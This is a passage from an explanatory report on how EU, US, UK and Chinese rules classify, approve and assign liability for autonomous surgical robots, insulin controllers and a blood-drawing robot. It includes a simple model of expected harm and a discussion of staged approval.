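Rule 22 depends on feedback from the patient, not on autonomy alone. TSolution One mills bone by itself, but it follows a plan that the surgeon approved before the operation, so Rule 22 probably does not apply to it. AquaBeam also follows a preset profile. A stapler that slows down in thick tissue does react to a measurement, but it is hard to call that measurement diagnostic. Rule 22 is much more likely to apply to a commercial version of SRT-H, which chooses each movement from what its cameras show, although it is debatable whether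 recognising a tube counts as diagnosis.

### Lower risk does not lower the class

Rule 22 puts automated external defibrillators in class III, even though their autonomy clearly makes them safer. The device reads the heart rhythm and allows a shock only for rhythms that need one, so a bystander with no training can use it. A manual defibrillator would be dangerous in the same bystander's hands, but it is ordinarily in the lower class IIb because it does not make the diagnosis.

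Manufacturers therefore can't get a closed-loop device into a lower risk class by showing that it is safer, but they can use those results in the clinical evaluation. There they must show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits, taking account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". For example, if an insulin controller prevents many episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, that benefit can justify some risk of software error that would be unacceptable in a device with little benefit.

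European rules could favour safer tools because they compare a device with the current state of the art, whereas a 510(k) applicant in the United States may compare its device with an old predicate. If sensing staplers were shown to halve leaks and surgeons generally adopted them, makers of plain staplers would have to justify their products in Europe against a higher standard.

The Johner Institute describes a harder case, in which the state of the art is a human surgeon and a robot does better, for example by reacting faster to sudden bleeding. The manufacturer then has to explain either why the robot is safe enough to act alone or why a person should still be involved. The regulation does not specify which answer is right.

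A closed-loop device can turn one wrong measurement into a wrong treatment before anyone has looked at it, so it makes sense to put these devices in a strict class and have an outside body examine each one closely. The weakness of Rule 22 is that it doesn't take into account experience with a type of device. In the United States, insulin controllers moved to class II once the FDA knew enough to write special controls. The European Commission can also reclassify a type of device on new scientific evidence, at a member state's request, but until it does, new insulin controllers stay in the same class as the first one, however well the type is understood.

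### When a medical device counts as high-risk AI

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. For products, activeMind.legal's *Article 6* gives two conditions, and a system must meet both:

1. The AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws.
2. That product needs a third-party assessment before sale.

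According to a Hogan Lovells table based on a joint FAQ that the EU's device and AI experts published in 2025, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet the second condition, as do some in class I, such as sterile ones. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use generally do not. Almost any AI-driven surgical robot on the market will therefore meet the condition.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the first condition more precise when it amended the Act in July 2026. A safety component is now a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health is one, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

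Maestro's maker, for example, could describe its self-moving camera as a convenience because it saves an assistant from holding the endoscope. But if the camera can lose sight of a bleeding vessel at a critical moment, its failure endangers the patient and the exception does not help. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), published in May, give practical examples, but they are not binding and may change.

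A manufacturer can't avoid high-risk status by having a person supervise the device. Mondaq reports that, in the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't affect the classification. That passage seems to concern a separate list of uses, such as recruitment, but the same should hold for devices, because neither condition for high-risk status mentions supervision. High-risk status doesn't change the device's class, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026).

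The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Software that merely follows rules written entirely by people is outside it. As a result, the two laws cover different devices:

| Device | Class III under Rule 22? | Human oversight under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller with fixed, hand-written rules | Yes | Probably not |
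| Navigation system like TruDi, with AI that labels anatomy | No | Probably yes |
| Robot that learns to operate and reacts to what it sees | Probably yes | Yes |
| Console robot without AI | No | No |

The table applies the legal text and does not report official decisions. The first row is the most surprising because the Act may not require human oversight of a simple controller that doses a sleeping patient, yet it requires oversight of a display that moves nothing.

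### What the overseer must be able to do

Manufacturers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which is the official text as amended, the people assigned to this task must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
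- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The manufacturer can build them into the machine, leave them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Under a separate article, the hospital must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

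The phrase "in a safe state" is valuable because stopping a device can itself harm the patient. A stop button that leaves a stapler closed on a half-cut blood vessel, or an insulin pump that only suspends delivery, might not satisfy it.

Article 14 sets no limit on how long a person may take to assume control or how far an instrument may travel in the meantime. Evidence from surgery suggests that a person with a stop button is often too slow. A manufacturer could add automatic limits, which would fit the requirement that oversight match the risk, but the article does not specify them.

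Article 14 also does not require a person to approve a robot's actions before it takes them, even when the action is cutting a bile duct. The article requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five. In the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians followed the advice even after training, so awareness alone probably does little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The analysis also predicts that a duty of awareness will be hard to enforce in court. An inspector can check whether a warning is in the manual much more easily than whether surgeons heed it.

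### What the 2026 law changed, and what may change next

The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. The European Union said it delayed them partly because technical standards were late.

Even then, the duties won't apply to every robot in use. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a model before that date, it may keep selling that model without meeting them unless the design changes significantly. A robot launched in July 2028 could therefore be on sale for years without complying with Article 14. This spares hospitals from replacing working machines, but gives companies a reason to put off improvements that would count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter a great deal if public hospitals count as public authorities.

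The larger dispute was over whether the Act's full requirements should apply to medical devices at all. The Act lists product laws in two sections. Products covered by the laws in Section A must meet the Act's requirements directly. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products under Section B, and lawmakers are to write similar requirements into those products' own laws. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move the laws in Section A to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes, but the final law moved only machinery. MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, was disappointed, and its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues for a single route through the device rules. Many medical robots are also machines, but a surgical robot presumably gains nothing from the change because the device regulation is still in Section A.

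The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, so manufacturers need not go through two separate procedures. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where it may limit a duty under the Act because device law already gives equal or better protection. It could limit Article 14, which covers human oversight, but the case for doing so looks weak, since the device regulation requires manufacturers to reduce use errors but has no general duty to make a device open to human oversight.

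A second proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025), could go further. It would revise the device regulation and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. If lawmakers adopt it in that form, Article 14 would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and human oversight would depend on what lawmakers write into device law. The proposal would also amend the annex that contains the class rules. Until it becomes law, manufacturers have to plan for August 2028.

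### Technical standards for autonomy and robot safety

Laws of this kind leave the engineering details to technical standards. These are voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow a relevant standard has to show in some other way that its device is safe. Two documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) deal with medical robots.

IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report, gives guidance rather than requirements. The four functions that Nagy and Haidegger describe (generating, selecting, executing and monitoring) come from this report. The designer works out whether a person or the machine performs each function, then uses this in the risk analysis and usability tests. For AquaBeam, the surgeon generates and selects the plan and the robot executes it. With HYDROS, software also generates part of the plan, so the designer has to examine a new hazard, which is that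 the surgeon might accept a misplaced landmark. An insulin controller performs all four functions overnight, and its designer can't count on anyone noticing a bad dose.

IEC 80601-2-77 sets safety requirements for surgical robots in particular. According to the Johner Institute, they include:

- risk management for each direction in which the robot can move;
- limits on force and speed;
- an emergency stop and a controlled stop;
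- protection against unintended movement;
- correct alignment between the surgeon's controls and the instrument.

The surgeon in the earlier example of the runaway cutter needed limits on speed. The alignment requirement ensures only that the instrument moves in the same direction as the surgeon's hand, which would not prevent a registration error in a bone-cutting robot.

The consultancy also expects that a robot will need independent monitoring for safety-critical decisions, because a single autonomous channel can't be relied on to detect its own errors. It warns that if a robot guides the surgeon by resistance in the handle, and the same handle passes on the feel of the tissue, the surgeon may be unable to tell whether the blade has met bone or the edge of the permitted zone.

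### Liability for software after 9 December 2026

If an approved device harms a patient, the patient may claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under both this directive and its 1985 predecessor, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

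Under the new directive, software, including AI, is a product, which was open to dispute before. Manufacturers can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it comes from an update they control or from the lack of a safety update. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn when they judge whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

Patients still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect, unless the manufacturer rebuts it, if:

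- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult.

A European patient who had a stroke after sinus surgery with a newly sold AI navigation system could ask for the system's logs and test results, much of which she could not obtain on her own. She would still need some evidence that the software was probably at fault, and a rise in adverse event reports might not be enough.

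The presumption about mandatory requirements also strengthens Article 14. From August 2028, if a new robot can't be stopped safely and a patient is injured as a result, the court would have to presume that the robot was defective. If a defect in the robot helped cause the injury, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the surgeon should have pressed the stop button sooner. It may be able to recover some of the money from the surgeon or hospital under national law. A company whose safety case relies on a human supervisor therefore keeps much of the financial risk if supervision fails.

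### Great Britain and China

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the EU's older device directive, which had no equivalent of Rule 22. Under the British classification rules, a closed-loop insulin system is a device that administers a drug, and on that basis it can be placed no higher than class IIb. The government has been planning reforms, so this difference from the EU rules may not last. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

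China takes experience into account more directly. In 2021 its National Medical Products Administration issued guidance that classifies AI medical software by what it does and how well established its algorithm is. If the algorithm is still unproven in medicine, software that supports clinical decisions, such as by proposing a treatment plan, is in class III, the highest of China's three classes. Software that only processes or measures data is in class II. The guidance covers software rather than robots, but it is closer to FDA's treatment of insulin controllers than to Rule 22, because a proven record can affect the class.

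## Should a tool that lowers risk be approved more readily?

Neither the FDA nor the European Union accepts less evidence from a manufacturer just because its device seems to make a procedure safer. Whether this should change depends partly on value judgments, such as how to weigh a patient hurt by a new machine against one hurt while waiting for it, but much of the disagreement is about measurable quantities.

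### A model of expected harm

Suppose a procedure injures 4% of patients when surgeons use a simple tool. A smart tool does part of the work itself, and with it the share of patients injured is:

*h* + *f*(1 − *c*)*d*

Here *h* is the harm that remains when the machine works correctly, and *f* is the share of operations in which it makes an error. *c* is the share of those errors that a person or an automatic limit catches in time, and *d* is the chance that an uncaught error injures the patient.

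In an invented example, *h* is 2%, *f* is 3%, *c* is 80% and *d* is 50%. Machine errors then injure 0.3% of patients, and the total injury rate is 2.3%, compared with 4% for the simple tool. If the machine instead errs in 6% of operations and nobody catches the errors, the total is 5% and the simple tool is safer. The table keeps *h* and *d* fixed and varies *f* and *c*.

| Machine's error rate | 80% of errors caught | 50% caught | None caught |
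|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 6% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.5% |

The smart tool is safer as long as uncaught errors occur in fewer than 4% of operations. If it makes errors less often than that, it is safer even without supervision, so supervision affects which option is safer only when errors are more frequent. A regulator should therefore probably look at the error rate first. Measuring it can also take fewer operations than measuring the injury rate. If the true error rate is 1%, a test of 200 operations has about an 85% chance of ruling out a rate above 4%, whereas a randomised trial would need about 1,650 patients in each group to reliably distinguish an injury rate of 2.3% from one of 4%.

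A trial that counts only injuries can also mislead. Suppose a machine errs in 15% of operations. If careful surgeons in the trial catch 80% of the errors, the injury rate is 3.5% and the machine looks safer than the simple tool. If surgeons in ordinary hospitals catch only half, the injury rate is 5.8%. The manufacturer should therefore report every error, including those that surgeons corrected.

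The result also depends on the size of the claimed benefit. If *h* is 3.5%, uncaught errors in 1% of operations would cancel the advantage. The model also treats all injuries as equally bad. With the first set of figures, injuries from machine errors would have to be about seven times as bad as ordinary complications to cancel the gain. A cut bile duct could easily be that much worse than a minor bleed.

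### The case for easier approval

Delaying approval of a safer tool also harms patients. Suppose surgeons would use the new tool in 20,000 operations a year, and it injures 2.3% of patients where the old one injures 4%. Each year of delay then leads to 340 more injuries. People rarely blame regulation for these injuries, because they look like ordinary complications of the old tool.

This calculation assumes that the claim is true. If the tool actually injures 5% of patients, a year of sales would cause 200 extra injuries. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and a year of testing would settle which is right. A regulator that wanted to minimise injuries should then approve the tool at once if the claim has more than a 37% chance of being true, provided that a bad tool would come off the market after a year. If a bad tool would stay on sale for five years, the chance would have to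 be above about 75%. The argument from delay is therefore much stronger when the regulator can find and withdraw a bad tool quickly.

Supporters of easier approval also point out that a simple tool's risk includes its user's errors. A patient can have a leak because the surgeon loaded staples of the wrong size, even though the stapler worked as designed. A fair comparison therefore counts every injury that occurs when ordinary surgeons use each tool, whoever made the mistake. This seems correct, but it means that injuries caused by a surgeon accepting a misplaced landmark count toward the smart tool's risk. Surgeons also know how a familiar tool tends to fail, which may help them respond when it does.

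If the safer tool needs more tests, it arrives later and costs more, and hospitals keep buying the worse one. The best reply to this objection is that regulators require those tests because they know too little about the new tool, and a tool can look safer even when they know less about it. Regulators can also reduce the unfairness by demanding more of the simple tool, as FDA did for staplers in 2021. That is probably the better remedy where the old tool has a poor record, although some makers might stop selling a cheap product that hospitals need.

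The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that centralised control tends to slow innovation and protect established companies, and that patients should be free to accept or decline AI in their surgery because they bear the risks. But patients need information to make that choice. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, want surgeons to be able to tell patients how the outcome might differ without the AI system. If a regulator approves a tool on little evidence, surgeons will be able to say little about that difference.

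### The case against

A tool's lower risk is unproven until someone tests the tool on patients. ROBODOC set hip stems straighter than surgeons did by hand, yet more hips dislocated in the robot group of the German trial. Many simple tools reach the market without clinical data, as supporters of easier approval can fairly point out, but that is a reason to test more simple tools and doesn't show that a smart tool lowers risk.

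Software errors also repeat in every unit that runs the same version. If a fault injures 1 patient in 1,000 and surgeons use the tool in 20,000 operations a year, about 20 people will be injured in the first year. They may be in 20 different hospitals, none of which sees a pattern. But a manufacturer can correct the software everywhere at once, which is faster than retraining every surgeon. This advantage depends on somebody collecting the reports in one place and on the correction not introducing a new fault.

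Supervisors may not catch the machine's errors. Besides automation bias, Hashimoto and colleagues describe confirmation bias, in which a surgeon who has already formed a view notices the AI output that agrees with it and discounts the rest. The AI then no longer works as a second opinion. In the model, however, poor supervision matters much less when the machine rarely errs, though a manufacturer can use this argument only if it has measured the error rate.

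Surgeons may also lose skill. Yang and colleagues raised the possibility that dexterity and basic surgical skills will decline as specialists move towards diagnosis and decisions, but they did not measure this, and the results of the colonoscopy studies conflict. If surgeons do lose skill, *c* falls over the years, so a tool could pass its trial and later become more dangerous without any change to its software. Surgeons would also get worse with the simple tool, which would make the smart one look better by comparison but leave patients worse off whenever the smart one was out of service. Hospitals can reduce the loss with regular practice, but a regulator would have to check that they provide it.

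Early approval can also weaken the incentive to run a trial. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a trial and could lose sales. Patients who can have the robot anyway have less reason to accept random assignment. The RACER-Knee trial appeared 11 years after FDA cleared Mako for total knee replacement, and it found no meaningful benefit for patients after one year. Still, it shows that trials can produce good evidence after clearance, and PROCEPT paid for a comparison with laser surgery after its waterjet robot was on the market.

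Finally, a bad robot could hurt the prospects of better ones. Yang and colleagues warned that poor risk management could provoke a backlash that holds up progress. Too much caution is also a risk, because surgeons cannot learn to trust robots they never use.

### Three tiers of evidence

A middle position sets the evidence according to how badly a machine could injure someone, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how independently it acts. Guzman and colleagues take roughly this view in the final version of their SAGES white paper, which appeared in June 2026. It keeps the three tiers of the 2025 draft:

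| Tier | Typical device | US route | Main evidence before sale | Monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Planning or analysis without direct guidance during the procedure | Streamlined 510(k) | Usability and basic security tests | Yearly performance summaries |
| Moderate risk | Real-time guidance, with the surgeon in control | 510(k) or De Novo | Clinical studies at several sites, showing results no worse than standard care | Quarterly reports and set thresholds for recall |
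| High risk | Device that can start an irreversible action by itself, or has no clear predicate | De Novo or PMA | Multi-phase trials, showing results better or no worse than standard care | Monthly reports, a compulsory registry and automatic shutdown triggers |

Under this scheme, a smart tool does not get easier approval for lowering risk, but it does not have to beat standard care either. That seems a reasonable balance. However, the scheme does not specify how much evidence is enough. The final version still requires trials with "n ≥ X" procedures and reports within "X hours" of a critical incident, without giving values for X.

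Guzman and colleagues also want proof that the software benefits patients, in addition to proof that it is accurate. For instance, AI that highlights anatomy during gallbladder surgery should be shown to reduce bile duct injuries. This is a sensible aim, but a trial would need over 9,000 patients in each group to show that a tool halves such a rare injury. Few companies could run that trial before they had a product to sell, so much of the proof would have to come afterwards.

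The top tier is based on both danger and novelty. It includes devices without clear predicates, and the final version adds technology that is hard to learn. A new machine could therefore be placed in the top tier even if the worst harm it is likely to cause is a bruise. The paper suggests adapting a European scoring system that considers the patient's condition and whether the software informs, drives or delivers treatment. Such a score might handle these cases better than three fixed tiers.

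### A blood-drawing robot: high autonomy, small harm

Aletta, a robot from the Dutch company Vitestro, draws blood from a patient's arm. FDA describes how it works:

1. The machine guides the patient to position the arm, and the patient or a supervisor presses a button.
2. The robot looks for a vein with near-infrared light and uses Doppler ultrasound, which detects blood flow, to tell veins from arteries. If it finds no suitable vein, it does not proceed.
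3. It applies a tourniquet, prepares the skin, inserts the needle, changes the tubes and puts on a bandage.

Aletta chooses a vein without anyone approving the choice, so it arguably has level 4 autonomy, which is higher than any surgical robot in the review by Lee and colleagues.

*Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (Giesen, 2026) describes a test of Aletta on 1,633 patients in three Dutch outpatient departments. Giesen is Vitestro's chief medical officer. The trade magazine CLP reports the main results, which can be compared with the figures the company presented a year earlier (Albert, 2025).

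| Measure | Company's figures, 2025 | Published trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the first needle | 95% | 94.5% |
| The same, in patients who said they were hard to draw from | 99% | 92.7% |
| Samples with burst red blood cells | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Adverse events | None related to the device | 0.6%, all mild |

The robot looks somewhat less impressive in the published trial, particularly in the patients who most need a better method, although the two sets of figures may cover different patients and count adverse events differently. The adverse events included fainting reactions and small bruises, according to The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026).

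The comparison with human staff is weaker than it looks. Veeva's *Autonomous blood drawing optimization and performance testing* lists the wider study as having a single group, so the researchers did not randomly assign patients to a robot or a person. The success rate also covers only patients in whom Aletta found a suitable vein. Albert reports that staff at one Chicago hospital succeed with the first needle about 92% of the time. If Aletta turned away one patient in ten, its success rate among all patients would be 85%. Turning a patient away is safe, however, because a person then draws the blood, as epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) notes.

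Other robots have had similar results. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reports 87% success in an early trial with 31 people. *Intelligent blood collection robot* reports 94.3% for a robot at a Shanghai hospital. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* explains that this figure comes from 6,255 patients who were willing to use the robot. People with difficult veins may have been less willing. In the same study, 154 volunteers gave blood to both the robot and a person, ten minutes apart. Eleven laboratory measures differed, but not enough to affect a diagnosis.

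In August 2026 the FDA authorised Aletta through the De Novo route for adults in outpatient settings. One trained person may oversee up to three machines but cannot watch three needles at once, so each machine must protect against fast errors itself. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops. Stopping a blood draw is nearly always safe, unlike stopping surgery halfway through a staple line.

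FDA evidently accepted high autonomy with light supervision because the likely harm is small, but it still required clinical data. The risk of rarer harms, such as a needle injuring a nerve or an artery, remains uncertain because a trial of this size could easily miss a serious injury that affects 1 patient in 1,000. Aletta therefore supports the middle position, but it also shows the weakness in the SAGES tiers. Because it acts by itself and had no predicate, it could belong in the top tier, where the multi-phase trials and monthly reports would be out of proportion to the harm it is likely to do.

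### How the approval route affects lawsuits

In the United States, the approval route also affects whom an injured patient can sue. A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing device requirements that differ from FDA's or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the law bars most state-law claims over the design or labelling of a device with a PMA. FDA has already judged that device safe and effective enough to sell, so a jury may not in effect demand a different design.

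A 510(k) clearance usually gives no such protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a cleared device because the review had only established that it resembled an older one. It is less clear whether a De Novo grant protects a manufacturer, since a court might treat the device's special controls as federal requirements. Even with a PMA device, a patient may be able to sue, for example if the manufacturer broke FDA's rules and state law imposes the same duty.

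So a manufacturer that takes the easier route remains exposed to lawsuits, which gives it a reason to test more than FDA requires. This incentive is fairly weak, because a patient has to prove that the device caused the injury, and the TruDi cases show how hard that can be when software is involved.

If FDA made approval easier by granting PMAs to autonomous robots on weak evidence, patients would lose both the thorough testing and most of their claims against the manufacturer. Congress could avoid this by withholding the manufacturer's protection from those claims until it had completed its follow-up studies.

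Protecting the manufacturer from liability could also shift claims to others. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that developers may be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn, and hospitals for careless deployment or oversight, while the surgeon remains the final decision-maker. They also ask whether a surgeon would be negligent for following a flawed recommendation or for ignoring a good one. If the law bars a claim against the developer, the patient will probably sue the surgeon or the hospital, even if the surgeon could not realistically have stopped the machine.

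### Approval in stages

Staged approval gives some patients early access to a promising tool and limits the harm if it turns out to be worse. Guzman and colleagues build on IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new surgical methods step by step. For a robot with AI, researchers would first test the AI separately and then use simulators. They would then treat the first patients, move to a larger group at several hospitals, run a randomised comparison, and continue with long-term monitoring. A regulator could permit limited sales before the randomised comparison and full sales after it.

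In the model, if the regulator allowed 1,000 operations at a few hospitals and recorded every one in a registry, the simple tool would injure about 40 patients. The smart tool would injure about 23 if its injury rate is 2.3%, and about 50 if its rate is 5%. A rule that stops sales at 35 injuries would nearly always separate those two cases. At the 5% rate, the smart tool would have caused about 10 extra injuries, compared with 200 in a year of unrestricted sales. But the rule works poorly for small differences, and would stop a tool with a rate of 3.5% about half the time even though that tool is slightly safer than the simple one.

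Registries can reveal problems with a device after it goes on sale. Australia's joint registry showed that patients with the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant, needed repeat operations unusually often, and the manufacturer recalled it worldwide in 2010. But surgeons had implanted it in roughly 90,000 people by then, which is a good argument for limiting early sales as well as recording them.

A registry that covers only the new tool would still leave doubts, because the first hospitals to get it may have better surgeons or healthier patients. The regulator could also record operations done with the simple tool, and draw lots to decide which hospitals get the new one first. The hospitals still waiting would provide a fair comparison, and no patient would wait longer than under an ordinary phased launch.

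The registry must also record the software version, since the product may change during the study. FDA already lets manufacturers agree on some changes in advance through a written plan. Guzman and colleagues explain that the plan describes each change, sets the tests it must pass, and assesses its benefits and risks. If a change makes the robot more independent, the robot should probably return to an earlier stage, because the injuries recorded so far came from a version that did less by itself.

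The stopping rule has to be in place before the first sale, when neither the company nor the surgeons have much invested in the result. It would be safer for the automatic shutdowns in the SAGES scheme to take effect between operations, because a robot that switches itself off during one could injure the patient.

Limits on use can also be so strict that too few patients are treated to produce the evidence, as was probably true of the on-site anaesthesia requirement for Sedasys. A regulator would do better to start with the uses where the tool improves most on the alternative, so that hospitals have a reason to use it and enough patients enter the registry.
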